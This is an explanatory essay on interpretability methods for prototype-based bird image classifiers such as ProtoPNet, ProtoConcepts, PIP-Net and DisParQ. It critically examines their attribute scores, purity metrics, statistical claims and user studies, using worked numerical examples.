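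The order of the five attributes' scores is safer to interpret than their size, because all five averages use the same photographs with the same weights. In their examples, Nauta and colleagues mostly use the scores to separate important attributes from unimportant ones. For one prototype, all three colour attributes (hue, saturation and contrast) were important, while shape and texture were not. Another depended only on shape, which its picture did not suggest, and a third only on texture. A prototype with a red patch did not depend on hue. For a Spotted Catbird prototype, the important attributes were texture, contrast and saturation. The local explanation of the catbird match had shape instead of saturation, which can happen because a global score is an average over many matches.

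### How the starting distance affects the scores

ProtoPNet's similarity score changes fastest near a perfect match, so the same change in distance can produce very different importance scores. The table assumes that e, the small constant in the similarity formula, is 0.0001 and that an alteration increases the squared distance by 0.05 in both rows.

| Squared distance before | Squared distance after | Similarity before | Similarity after | Local score |
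|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 4.61 | 2.87 | 1.74 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.06 |

The close match has a local score about 28 times as high as the distant one, partly because the distances are squared. The patch in the top row moves by at least 0.145 in unsquared distance. If the patch in the bottom row moved just as far, directly away from the prototype, its squared distance would rise from 0.50 to about 0.73 and its local score would be 0.23, still less than a seventh of the top row's 1.74.

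The local score is a reasonable measure of what the prediction depends on, but a poor measure of how strongly a prototype encodes an attribute. An alteration with a score of 1.74 lowers the species' total more than one with a score of 0.06, as long as no other cell becomes the best match. But if one prototype has a hue score of 1.74 and another has 0.06, that does not show that the first encodes colour more strongly, since it may only have had a closer match.

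Within a single match, all five alterations start from the same distance, so the attribute with the highest score is the one whose alteration moved the patch furthest from the prototype. The pelican's hue and shape scores can therefore be compared with each other. Comparing the pelican's hue score with the catbird's requires knowing how close both matches were originally. The simplest remedy would be to print the original similarity score next to the five attribute scores, or to report the change in distance as well.

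Weighting by similarity makes the problem worse in the global scores, because photographs that match closely have both larger weights and larger local scores. If the two rows of the table were a prototype's only training photographs, its global score would be 1.41, compared with a plain average of 0.90, and the close match would supply 99 per cent of the weighted sum. A prototype that fits its species closely will therefore tend to score higher on every attribute than one that fits loosely, even if an alteration moves their patches by the same amount.

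The extreme case is the photograph that the prototype came from, whose distance is exactly zero after projection. Increasing the squared distance to 0.05 lowers the score by 6.17 points. With e set to 0.00001, the same change would lower it by 8.47 points, even though the bird and the network's features would be the same. The choice of e hardly affects the scores in the table, because the distances there are much larger than e. But Nauta and colleagues do not give the value they used, so the scores of nearly perfect matches are hard to compare with those from another study.

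The scale of the scores also depends on the model. With the ProtoTree's formula, the changes in the table would lower the score by 0.12 and 0.02, a ratio of about seven instead of 28. The method can be applied to both kinds of network, but the same score means something different in each.

### Finding redundant prototypes

Comparing the global scores of two prototypes is safer when their latent vectors are close together, because every patch is then at nearly the same distance from both. Nauta and colleagues use this kind of comparison to look for redundant prototypes. Several of a species' ten prototypes often show the same part of the bird. They may complement one another, for example if one responds to a wing's colour and another to its pattern, but if they respond to the same attributes, some are unnecessary.

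Each of the 200 species in CUB has ten prototypes, which form 45 pairs, so there are 9,000 pairs of prototypes from the same species. Nauta and colleagues found that 194 of these pairs, or 2.2 per cent, were close in latent space (less than 0.15 apart) without being identical. Another 82 of the 2,000 prototypes were exact copies of another prototype. Identical pairs can arise during projection, when the same training patch is nearest to two different prototypes. The two then have the same picture, the same similarity score for every image and the same importance scores. Comparing their vectors is enough to find them. The attribute scores are more useful for pairs that are close but not identical, because they can show whether the remaining difference matters.

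In most of the close pairs, the two prototypes also had similar global scores, so Nauta and colleagues conclude that the network contains redundant prototypes beyond the exact duplicates. They also found exceptions. In one group of three prototypes showing a similar part of a bird, two depended on much the same attributes, but the third depended on different ones. A developer judging by the pictures alone might have removed the third as a duplicate.

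Scores within close pairs agree partly because of how they are computed. If two vectors are almost the same, any patch, altered or not, is almost equally far from both, so their local scores can differ much only for patches that nearly coincide with one of them. Nauta and colleagues also regard the agreement as evidence that the explanations are consistent and robust, but for the closest pairs the formula would produce it regardless of what the scores measured.

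They defined visual similarity as closeness in latent space so that nobody had to judge by eye whether two prototypes show the same part. This makes the analysis repeatable, but it relies on the network's distances, and attribute scores are computed precisely because those distances disagree with human judgement. The search can miss two prototypes that look the same to a person but lie far apart in latent space. Such a pair would confuse a user more than exact duplicates would, because she would see two similar pictures with different similarity scores and no visible reason for the difference.

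Redundant prototypes lengthen the explanation and can distort it. Two identical prototypes count the same patch twice in the species' total, and a user who sees two good matches may take them for independent evidence. Merging the pair and adding their weights would remove one picture from the explanation without changing any prediction. Merging prototypes that are only nearly identical could change some predictions, and Nauta and colleagues suggest testing how ProtoPNet performs without such prototypes.

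## Whether attribute scores are faithful and generalise

The pelican and the catbird show how attribute scores can explain a match, but a plausible explanation can be wrong. The scores are faithful if the network's similarity depends on the attributes with high scores, and they generalise if other photographs give similar scores. Nauta and colleagues looked for evidence of both in a ProtoPNet with a DenseNet-121 backbone and 2,000 prototypes, trained on CUB.

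The network's accuracy is 77.4 per cent in one version of the paper and 78.3 per cent in the revision of March 2021. Chen and colleagues had reported 80.2 per cent for the same backbone. Nauta and colleagues did not know why theirs was lower, but they noticed overfitting, meaning that the network fitted its training photographs more closely than new ones. The lower accuracy is not a problem, because the method has to explain whatever prototypes a network has. The overfitting matters more, because it probably makes matches closer in training photographs than in test photographs, and closeness affects the scores.

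### Why neither users nor labels could check the scores

Nauta and colleagues rejected two obvious tests, one of which was to ask people whether an explanation looks right. The method exists because people and the network can judge likeness differently, so a correct explanation may look wrong to people. For the Spotted Catbird prototype, most people would probably find "green" more convincing than "dots". Their ratings would measure how well the scores fit human expectations.

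The other test is to compare the scores with a ground truth, a list of what each prototype depends on. No such list exists for a network trained on photographs. CUB's labels describe the birds' features, but a network may have learned to use any of those features or none.

These are good reasons not to use plausibility ratings or CUB's labels as the standard, but they do not rule out every user study. An experimenter could show people a prototype and two patches, and ask which patch the network scores higher. Answers would be checked against the network's own scores, so it would not matter whether people agreed with the network. If people answered correctly more often when they also saw the attribute scores, the attribute scores would have improved simulatability. With about 350 independent answers in each condition, the experiment would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from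 60 to 70 per cent correct. Nauta and colleagues claim that their explanations improve simulatability, but they support this with examples and did not measure it.

They also report that the scores often match what a person can see in the prototype, "showing that our explanations are reasonable". This appeals to the same human expectations that make user ratings a poor test. It also makes the scores almost impossible to prove wrong, because agreement with the picture is counted as support for them, while disagreement is taken to mean that the prototype is misleading. Only evidence independent of both can show whether the scores or the picture is wrong.

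### Checking misleading prototypes against other species

For a few misleading prototypes, Nauta and colleagues found such evidence in the test photographs of other species that matched the prototype best. Photographs of the prototype's own species are less useful because the features occur together in them. Every Spotted Catbird is both green and spotted, but another species may have spots without being green.

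One prototype seemed to show webbed feet, but its best matches in other species indicated that it responded to red feet. Another seemed to show a red eye, but its best matches had stripes around an eye. The best matches for a Spotted Catbird prototype shared dots that contrasted strongly with their background, rather than a green colour. Nauta and colleagues take these matches as confirmation of the global scores. However, a method that always rated hue as unimportant would also do well on the eye and the catbird, and would fail only on the feet.

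This check usefully complements the scores because it uses unaltered photographs, so flaws in the five alterations cannot have produced the matches. It is much better at ruling out an attribute than at confirming one. One clear example of a green prototype matching a brown bird with a high similarity score is enough to show that green is not necessary for a high score. But if the best matches all have dots, the network may still be responding to something else they share, such as strong contrast, the size of the pale areas or the position of the bird's body. Similarly, birds with red feet may also tend to stand in similar places or have legs of a similar thickness.

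The large number of photographs makes coincidences more likely. For each prototype, CUB's test set has about 5,765 photographs of other species, and the few that match best will almost always share some striking feature. An observer who already knows the scores is likely to notice the feature they suggest. To show that the prototype responds to red feet, one would also have to look at the red-footed birds that matched it badly. If there were many, red feet could not be sufficient for a good match.

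Nauta and colleagues chose their three cases, out of 2,000 prototypes, as illustrations, so the cases can't show how often the scores are right. Even if the scores had passed on three prototypes drawn at random, the result would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a success rate as low as 37 per cent. The cases do show that misleading prototypes exist and that the scores can identify the right attribute in some of them.

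A researcher could run a larger version of the check without much difficulty by drawing 100 prototypes at random and showing their best matches in other species to people who have not seen the scores. These people would name what the matches have in common, and the researcher would count how often their answers agree with the scores. If they agreed for 80 of the 100 prototypes, the standard error would be four percentage points. The researcher could also use CUB's descriptive labels, which include leg colour. For each prototype, a program could compare the similarity scores of red-legged birds with those of all other birds, which would include bad matches as well as good ones.

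Researchers in the field often relied on selected examples. Nauta and other colleagues later reviewed more than 300 papers on explainable AI and found that one in three used only anecdotal evidence and one in five included a user study. They also collected 29 quantitative methods for evaluating explanations.

### The spread of the global scores

Nauta and colleagues also found that the median global score across all prototypes was about zero for each of the five attributes. Hue and shape scores varied widely, while contrast, saturation and texture scores stayed closer to the median.

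Nauta and colleagues conclude from the medians that the five alterations are about equally strong and that ProtoPNet uses the five attributes to a similar extent. A median near zero does rule out an alteration so strong that its attribute would look important for every prototype. But an alteration too weak to change anything would also give a median of zero, so the medians cannot confirm that the strengths are equal. Nor can they show that the network uses the attributes equally, because Nauta and colleagues had tuned the alterations to have equal average effects on the network.

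A median of zero also means that about half of the prototypes have a score of zero or less for each attribute. Negative scores probably arise because many photographs do not contain the prototype's feature, since it would be strange for a prototype to encode a feature that usually matches better when altered. Suppose that 30 photographs of a prototype's own species each have a similarity of 4, and that shifting the hue lowers it by 0.5. The other 5,964 photographs each have a similarity of 0.5, and the shift raises it by 0.03. The photographs of the prototype's own species contribute 30 × 4 × 0.5 = 60 to the weighted sum, and the others contribute 5,964 × 0.5 × (−0.03) = −89. Dividing the total by the sum of the weights, 3,102, gives a global hue score of −0.01. A user would conclude that hue does not matter to this prototype, although it matters in every photograph where the feature is present.

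The difference in spread is harder to dismiss. Nauta and colleagues conclude that hue and shape can matter a great deal or very little, depending on the prototype, while the other three attributes usually have a moderate influence. They point out that hue and shape are also among the more effective ways to help people distinguish marks on a chart, but this is weak evidence about a network. Part of the spread in the hue scores may come from the variety of colours in the photographs rather than from what the prototypes encode, because a hue shift hardly changes grey birds. The shape scores may also vary partly because the warp moves some features out of their cells, which probably happens more often to small features.

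### The claim that the scores generalise

In the March 2021 version, Nauta and colleagues compare global scores from the training photographs with those from the test photographs. They conclude from a series of Welch t-tests that there is "no significant difference", but the printed p-values, below 3.5^-11, would indicate a significant difference.

Welch's t-test compares the means of two groups without assuming that their scores vary equally. It divides the difference between the means by its standard error:

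t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the mean of a group, s its standard deviation and n its size. A large p-value would give no reason to think the means differ. Read literally, 3.5^-11 is about one in a million. If it is a misprint for 3.5 × 10^-11, the p-value is about one in 29 billion. Either value is strong evidence that the training and test means differ.

A p-value this small would support the claim if it came from another kind of test, such as a test of correlation, where it would mean that prototypes with high scores on the training photographs also tend to score high on the test photographs. The error may therefore be in the name of the test, the printed number or the interpretation.

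Other numbers in the paper also need some caution. For pairs of prototypes less than 0.15 apart in latent space, Nauta and colleagues report a mean distance of 0.129 and a standard deviation of 0.103. Distances between 0 and 0.15 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above 0.052, so at least one of the printed figures must be wrong.

Even if the training and test means differ, the difference could be too small to matter. If each test compared 2,000 training scores with 2,000 test scores, a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations would give a p-value of 3.5 × 10^-11. Nauta and colleagues treated the five global scores of a prototype as a point in five dimensions, and found that two prototypes of the same species were 0.119 apart on average. That distance corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.04 for each attribute, so a shift of about 0.008 in the mean would be enough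 to produce the printed p-value.

Another reason to expect such a shift is that the training set, unlike the test set, contains the photograph that each prototype came from. The match there is perfect, and any alteration removes several points of similarity. With a similarity of 9.2 and a local score of 6, that photograph alone could add 0.02 to a global score in the example above, and more if the other photographs matched less well. Leaving it out of the global score would make the comparison fairer and would probably make the score describe the prototype better.

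A larger problem is that Welch's test compares averages over all prototypes, while a user wants to know whether one prototype's scores would be the same with other photographs. The table shows four invented prototypes.

| Prototype | Hue score from training photographs | Hue score from test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.12 |
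| Mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The means are identical, so the test would find no difference, with a p-value of 1. Yet the scores do not generalise, because the prototype that depends most on hue in one set depends on it least in the other. Conversely, if every prototype scored 0.01 lower on the test photographs, every explanation would stay practically the same, but with 2,000 prototypes the p-value would be tiny.

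A better analysis would compute each prototype's five scores on the training photographs and again on the test photographs, then measure the distance between the two results. Nauta and colleagues' figures provide a scale for this distance. Two prototypes of the same species are 0.119 apart on average, and two that almost coincide in latent space are 0.013 apart. The explanation would be stable if a prototype's training and test scores were typically about 0.01 apart, but at 0.1 apart the scores would hardly distinguish one prototype from another. The researcher could also report how often the most important attribute stays the same, since users are most likely to remember that attribute.

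To support a claim of no meaningful difference, the researcher would need an equivalence test. The researcher first chooses the largest difference that would be unimportant, such as 0.02, and then calculates a 90 per cent confidence interval for the actual difference. The researcher concludes that the scores are equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −0.02 and 0.02. An observed difference of 0.008 with an interval from 0.006 to 0.010 would pass, even though it also differs significantly from zero. Testing the average difference would answer the question Nauta and colleagues asked. The same test could be run on each prototype, with intervals calculated by repeatedly resampling the photographs, to show what share of the explanations are stable.

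CUB's training and test photographs come from the same collection, so stable scores across the two would not show that the explanations hold for photographs taken with another camera or in another season or country.

### From an alteration to an attribute

The case for faithfulness is stronger, because each local score comes from an experiment on the network itself rather than on a simpler model of it. If denoising a photograph lowers a prototype's score by 0.75, the match depended on something that the denoising changed. Calling the result a texture score is more doubtful, because it assumes that the denoising changed only texture.

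Denoising can also affect shape, because smoothing can blur thin legs and the tip of a narrow beak, which may be only a few pixels wide. Nauta and colleagues tried to keep this effect small but did not measure it. Changing shape can also affect texture, since a wave that bends a beak also bends the bars on a feather.

The overlap matters most when a prototype has high scores for both shape and texture, because the prototype may depend on both attributes or on one that both alterations damage. An explanation is easier to trust when the scores differ sharply and the prototype seems to depend on a single attribute. If the texture score is high and the shape score is near zero, an accidental change of shape during denoising is unlikely to explain the texture score, because the warp changes shape much more and had almost no effect.

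Altering attributes in combination would give more information than altering each one separately. Suppose a match has a similarity of 4, which falls to 1 if either hue or shape is altered, and to 0.8 if both are. Each attribute scores 3 separately, although altering both removes only 3.2 points. With all the combinations, the program could calculate exact Shapley values, which here would be 1.6 for each attribute and add up to the actual fall. Five attributes can be left alone or altered in 32 combinations, so the global scores for CUB would take 191,808 passes through the backbone instead of 35,964. This method would handle attributes that the network uses together, but it would not help if one alteration damages the wrong attribute.

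The alterations also change the whole photograph, so a hue score may include the effect of recolouring the leaves around a bird. To measure this effect, a researcher could alter only the patch, then everything except the patch, and compare how far the similarity score falls each time. The edge between the altered and unaltered areas would have to be gradual, because a sharp edge would add a new feature to the image.

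Two alterations with the same average strength can also affect a single prototype unequally, because one may change the whole photograph and the other only part of it. If one changes all 49 cells equally and the other changes only the five that contain the bird, the second must change those five cells 9.8 times as much to have the same mean effect. Prototypes of bird parts would then react more to the second alteration, even if they depended no more on its attribute than on the other's.

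The scores should reveal some differences between alterations, including the direction in which each one moves a patch. The table shows the effect of moving a patch by 0.1 in each of three directions, starting at an unsquared distance of 0.3 from a prototype, where the similarity is 2.49 (with e = 0.0001).

| Direction of movement | New squared distance | New similarity | Local score |
|---|---|---|---|
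| Directly away from the prototype | 0.16 | 1.98 | 0.51 |
| At a right angle | 0.10 | 2.40 | 0.10 |
| Directly towards the prototype | 0.04 | 3.26 | −0.76 |

The alteration moves the patch's vector by the same distance each time, but it removes much of what the patch shares with the prototype only in the first row, which is a real difference in what the match depends on. The local score also depends on how far the vector moves. If the patch moved directly away from the prototype by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the score would rise from 0.51 to 0.88, possibly only because the alteration was stronger in that part of the photograph. Printing the distance moved next to each score would let a user tell these two causes apart, and the network already computes the vectors needed for it.

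Finally, some alterations produce pictures unlike anything in the training set, which contains many blue birds but perhaps no purple ones. The network may respond erratically to a purple bird. The fall in similarity is real, but it may be weaker evidence of how the network separates birds in ordinary photographs. The matches with other species avoid this problem because they show how the prototype responds to colours that real birds have.

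### Which colour is important

A faithful score can still tell the user too little. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, object that methods of this kind produce ambiguous statements such as "color is important" without specifying which colour. They built a network that processes colour separately, but their objection holds regardless of how well that network works.

Sometimes the picture shows which colour matters, as it does for the pelican's orange beak. But if a patch contains both blue and orange feathers, the hue score is the same whichever of them matters. The score also doesn't measure how much the colour could vary. If the program turns orange into blue, a prototype that matches anything from yellow to red and one that matches only a particular orange could both have high hue scores.

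More alterations could answer part of this objection. A program could shift the hue in 12 equal steps around the colour circle, rather than once, and record the similarity after each. If the similarity stayed high for small shifts and fell for larger ones, the user would learn the range of colours that match the prototype. The program could also shift only the blue pixels and then only the orange ones to find out which of the two colours matters. Each photograph would need more passes through the network, which is practical for a few prototypes but would take a lot of computation for 2,000.

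Shape and texture scores have the same ambiguity. A high shape score for a patch of a bird's head could refer to the beak, the outline of the crown or the curve of a stripe. This ambiguity is harder to remove than it is for colour, because colours have a natural order that a program can step through, while there is no similar scale from a hooked beak to a straight one.

### Tests with known causes

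Nauta and colleagues' evaluation covers one dataset and one backbone. Other backbones could give very different scores, since Doshi and colleagues found that networks differ greatly in how well they recognise shape. The results for DenseNet-121, such as the wide spread of hue and shape scores, are therefore weak evidence about other prototype models. This is not a flaw in the method, because a developer can compute new scores for each network. Cars would be a useful comparison because two cars of the same model can have different colours. Prototypes trained on cars should therefore depend less on hue than those trained on birds, and the scores should show this if the alterations were kept at the same strengths for both.

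Elhadri and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluations and benchmarks among the open problems of prototype models, and they call for benchmarks with both synthetic and real images. Another problem they list as still open is that a match does not show whether the network compared shape, colour or texture.

Tests with a known cause can sometimes use real photographs instead of synthetic images. A developer could train a second ProtoPNet on photographs with randomly shifted hues, so that hue no longer helps to identify a species. The second network's hue scores should then be much lower than the first's. The developer would have to keep the strengths set for the first network, since tuning them again could hide the difference.

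Synthetic images offer more control. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) created FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds whose parts a researcher can remove or exchange. To check an explanation that points to the beak, the researcher can generate the same bird without a beak and see how the network's output changes. Testing attribute scores requires finer changes, such as showing the same beak in another colour or the same wing without its pattern.

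If synthetic species differed only in beak colour, the classification as a whole would have to depend on hue, but individual prototypes would not. Some could represent a wing that all the species share, and low hue scores would be correct for them. A more direct test is to generate each bird with and without its pattern and record how far a prototype's similarity falls when the pattern is absent. The researcher would then denoise the patterned image, as Nauta and colleagues do, and compare the two falls. If they were close for most prototypes, the texture score would be measuring texture. If denoising also lowered the similarity on birds generated without any pattern, the size of that fall would show how much of the score comes from something else.

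## Showing a prototype as several images

An attribute score can show that colour matters to a prototype, but not which colour. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) suggests showing the user several training patches for each prototype instead of one. A single patch of a blue wing could stand for its colour, its shape or its pattern. If the other patches show a head and a tail in the same shade of blue, the user can rule out shape and conclude that the prototype probably stands for that shade.

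This works only if the patches differ in other ways. Ten blue wings from one species would share colour, shape and pattern, so they would leave the user almost as unsure as a single wing.

### Prototypes that contain many patches

In ProtoPNet, only the source patch is sure to match a prototype exactly. ProtoConcepts, the method that Ma and colleagues propose, turns each prototype into a ball in latent space, with a centre and a learned radius r. Every training patch inside the ball represents the prototype equally well, because they all receive the same similarity score. If d is the squared distance between a patch and the centre, the score is the smaller of two numbers:

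log((d + 1) / (d + e)) and log((r + 1) / (r + e))

The first is ProtoPNet's usual score, and the second caps the score inside the ball. (The formula compares r with a squared distance, so r is strictly the square of the radius.) With r = 0.1 and e = 0.0001, patches at squared distances of 0.02 and 0.08 score 3.93 and 2.60 in ProtoPNet, but both score 2.40 in ProtoConcepts. A patch outside the ball, at a squared distance of 1, scores 0.69 with either method.

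The cap also makes it harder for one near-perfect match to determine a classification. For ProtoPNet, Ma and colleagues set the initial radius r to 7.5, which would cap every score at 0.13. They also penalise large radii during training.

Patches in a ball can differ from each other even if their scores are equal. Two patches on opposite sides of the ball are each at a squared distance of at most r from the centre, but the squared distance between them can be as large as 4r. One could resemble the centre in colour and the other in texture.

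Ma and colleagues change the cluster cost to fill the balls with patches. ProtoPNet's version requires only one prototype of the right species to lie close to some patch in each training photograph. Their version extends this to the k closest prototypes of that species. With k = 10, which they use for ProtoPNet, all ten prototypes of a species move towards a patch in every photograph of that species. They skip projection, and at the end of training they remove any ball that contains no training patch.

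Both k and the starting radius affect how many prototypes remain. In a ProtoPool with 202 prototypes, only 50 balls contained a patch when k = 1, and accuracy was 67.7 per cent after the rest were removed. With k = 10, 188 balls remained and accuracy was 85.2 per cent. Lowering the starting radius from 4.5 to 4.0 left 61 balls, while raising it to 5.0 kept all 202. Ma and colleagues warn that a ball that is too large collects patches with little in common. This would not necessarily lower accuracy, which was still 85.0 per cent at the largest radius.

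ProtoConcepts has little effect on accuracy. Ma and colleagues added it to ProtoPNet, TesNet and ProtoPool with several backbones. Across nine comparisons on CUB, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 1.2.

An example from Ma and colleagues shows how extra patches can correct a wrong guess about what a prototype represents. For a male ruby-throated hummingbird, ProtoPNet displayed a prototype with a red throat, which seems an obvious reason for the classification because the throat distinguishes the male from the female. The ProtoConcepts prototype for the same photograph included patches with both red and grey throats. Ma and colleagues conclude that it may represent the grey head and its transition to the body more broadly. However, they trained the two networks separately, so the ProtoConcepts patches do not show what ProtoPNet's prototype represented. The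 same caution applies to their Spotted Catbird example, where the extra patches suggest that the prototype represents texture. Attribute scores suggested the same for a catbird prototype in another network.

Some balls have no clear common feature. One ProtoPool prototype included yellow heads and black bodies, but also a bird with red and white stripes. Ma and colleagues argue that this is useful to know, because the user can decide not to trust the prototype. A single patch from the same ball might have looked clear.

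### Two views of one patch

ProtoConcepts gathers patches by species, and nothing in its training checks whether they look alike. PIP-Net has a training term for this purpose, which pushes a patch towards the same prototype in two altered views of an image. Nauta and colleagues calculate it from the patch's vectors in the two views, z′ and z″, in which each number stands for one prototype:

alignment loss = −log(z′ · z″), averaged over all patches

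The dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The table shows a patch divided between only two prototypes, A and B.

| First view (A, B) | Second view (A, B) | Dot product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.71 |

In the third row, the two views match exactly, but the loss is still 0.69. The loss reaches zero only when the model assigns the patch entirely to the same prototype in both views, so this term also penalizes splitting a patch between prototypes.

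The alterations determine what the network learns to ignore. If they change the colours slightly, for example, the network learns to assign a patch to the same prototype despite small differences in colour. An attribute that the alterations don't change can still cause a match, whether or not people would notice it.

The alignment loss also compares a patch only with another view of the same patch, so it cannot directly train the network to group the wings of two different birds together.

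### Purity, and what it leaves open

PIP-Net displays each prototype as the ten patches that match it best. To check whether these patches belong together, Nauta and colleagues use purity, the share of the ten that contain the same body part. They count a part as present if its marked centre lies within the 32-by-32-pixel patch. If eight of a prototype's ten patches contain the bird's eye, and no other part appears more often, its purity is 0.8. The table gives the average purity of the prototypes on CUB's test photographs.

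| Model | Purity |
|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 0.14 |
| ProtoPool | 0.36 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.46 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet backbone, first training stage only | 0.29 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet backbone, fully trained | 0.65 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt backbone, first training stage only | 0.60 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt backbone, fully trained | 0.93 |

The fairest comparison is between ProtoPNet and PIP-Net with a ResNet backbone, where PIP-Net's purity is 0.19 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing PIP-Net's backbone to ConvNeXt adds another 0.28, so much of its best score comes from the backbone. The alignment loss does not account for all of the rest, because purity rises by about a third of a point once the network also learns the species. Part of this rise may come from discarding prototypes that are not relevant to any species.

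A prototype can have low purity and still be easy to understand. Nauta and colleagues point out that a prototype for anything bright blue, or for tree leaves, has a clear meaning but doesn't correspond to a single body part. Misplaced patches can also lower purity, which may have affected the ProtoTree's score.

High purity means that most of the patches show the same part of the bird, but it does not identify which attribute the prototype depends on. If all ten patches contain a bird's eye, purity is 1 whether the prototype depends on the colour of the eye, the ring around it, a stripe beside it or the texture of the surrounding feathers.

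### Splitting prototypes that mix two concepts

Even PIP-Net has prototypes whose ten patches fall into two groups, such as heads and wings. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) let users split such a prototype with a method called YoursProtoP:

1. The user sees the ten patches and labels each one as concept A, concept B or something else.
2. The program copies the prototype, including its weights for each species.
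3. It trains the original to respond to the A patches and the copy to respond to the B patches. A third set of patches, which strongly match other prototypes, teaches both of them what to ignore. The rest of the network stays frozen.
4. It resets the two prototypes' weights in the last layer and trains them for one pass through the data.

This changes the model itself, so a head and a wing that used to count as the same evidence can now count separately.

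A program can also find candidates for splitting. It compares the latent vectors of a prototype's patches and looks for two groups, each made up of patches that are all similar to one another. It ranks highest the prototypes whose two groups differ most. On CUB, Michalski and colleagues split the ten highest-ranked prototypes into the groups the program found. Average purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90, while accuracy stayed at 84.3 per cent.

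That is an improvement of about half a patch in ten, for only the ten selected prototypes. Michalski and colleagues list the 0.90 next to averages over all the prototypes in other models, which makes YoursProtoP look better by comparison than it is. The unchanged accuracy is weak evidence that users could split many prototypes safely, since a PIP-Net with this backbone has about 500 prototypes. On FunnyBirds, the dataset of computer-generated birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased.

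Michalski and colleagues recruited 54 people for their user study through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and assigned 18 to each of three datasets. Each person judged ten prototypes that the program had ranked as the most mixed, labelled the patches of any they found inconsistent, and then compared the new prototypes with the old ones. This took six to ten minutes on average.

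| Dataset | Prototypes judged inconsistent (%) | New prototypes judged more consistent (%) | Agreement between users on labels (%) | Agreement between users and program (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 91.7 | 88.3 | 89 | 92 |
| Stanford Cars | 86.1 | 84.2 | 87 | 78 |
| Oxford Pets | 70.6 | 80.4 | 50 | 54 |

The high agreement on birds and cars suggests that people saw much the same groups as one another and as the program, but they did not for pets. If those figures cover only labels A and B, random labelling would produce 50 per cent. Michalski and colleagues suggest that the pet prototypes may have mixed more than two concepts, which their method can separate only in several rounds.

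The first two columns of results are less convincing. The instructions were to call a prototype inconsistent if its patches could be divided into two distinct groups, which a person can do with almost any ten pictures. The study did not include ordinary prototypes for comparison, so it is unclear how many participants would have wanted to split those too. When participants judged the result, the screen showed which set came from their own labels, which may have encouraged them to prefer it.

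The CUB results also show that purity captures little of what makes a prototype look consistent to people. Prototypes chosen in the same way had an average purity of 0.84, meaning that on average more than eight of their ten patches contained the same body part. Participants nevertheless found 91.7 per cent of them inconsistent. Neighbouring parts may explain some of this, since one patch can contain both an eye and a throat. But participants may also have separated patches by an attribute such as colour. Michalski and colleagues' own example of a mixed prototype combines throats and heads of different colours.

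### Whether people can work out the common feature

A person can find a set of patches consistent and still be wrong about what it represents, so a better test is to ask participants a question with a correct answer.

Ma and colleagues ran a test based on HIVE's distinction task. They picked ten test photographs at random and found the two species that the model ranked most likely for each. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw the prototypes for both species and tried to identify the one that the model had predicted. The 49 people who saw ProtoConcepts explanations were right 62.1 per cent of the time. The 49 who saw ProtoPNet explanations were right 51.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. These counts exclude one unusable response from each group.

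The 10.6-point difference has a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 18 points, so it is unlikely to be due to the choice of participants. The choice of photographs is a bigger problem, because with ten questions the difference is about one more correct answer per person. A single photograph for which the new explanation was much clearer could have produced all of it. Seeing more patches may also have helped participants recognise the species even if they did not understand the prototypes.

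*DisParQ*, by Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026), includes a larger study with a task closer to the question here. It starts from DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels, and learns a dictionary of 1,024 concepts that serve as prototypes. It describes each image with at most 16 of them and assigns every location to exactly one concept. A separate code records how a concept appears in that image, such as which type of wheel a car has.

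Pardyl and colleagues asked 120 participants to judge prototypes from DisParQ, PIP-Net and CFM, a method that names its concepts in words. The images came from CUB, Stanford Cars and PartImageNet, a collection of images of objects with labelled parts. Participants first rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each prototype captured the same part, and rated DisParQ's prototypes significantly higher than the other two methods' (p < 0.001). They then saw four regions of a new image and picked the one they thought matched the prototype. They chose correctly 69 per cent of the time for DisParQ, 60 per cent for PIP-Net and 53 per cent for CFM, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. If participants guessed at random whenever they did not know the answer, they knew it in about 59, 47 and 37 per cent of cases.

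This is better evidence than the ratings because participants had to apply what they had inferred to a new image. But four regions of one object usually show different parts, so someone who has worked out that a prototype stands for beaks can pick the beak without knowing whether its colour or its shape matters.

The lead over PIP-Net may also depend on the backbone. In the paper's automatic comparisons, Pardyl and colleagues ran PIP-Net on DINOv2, and its purity on CUB was 0.47, about half of what Nauta and colleagues had measured with ConvNeXt. DisParQ's purity was 0.55. If participants judged the DINOv2 version, they saw less pure prototypes than PIP-Net produces with ConvNeXt.

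In *ProDG*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) generate pictures to explain an ordinary, already trained classifier. They use no photographs from its training set, which could be useful where the data are confidential. They first recombine the classifier's feature channels so that each responds to one visual feature as far as possible, and they reverse this step in the last layer so that the predictions stay the same. They then adjust the prompts of an image generator, FLUX, until its pictures activate one channel much more strongly than the others. They measure this with a score that they also call purity, although it has nothing to do with body parts. If three channels had activations of 3, 4 and 0, the second would score 4 / √(9 + 16) = 0.8. The optimisation also rewards variety among the pictures for each channel.

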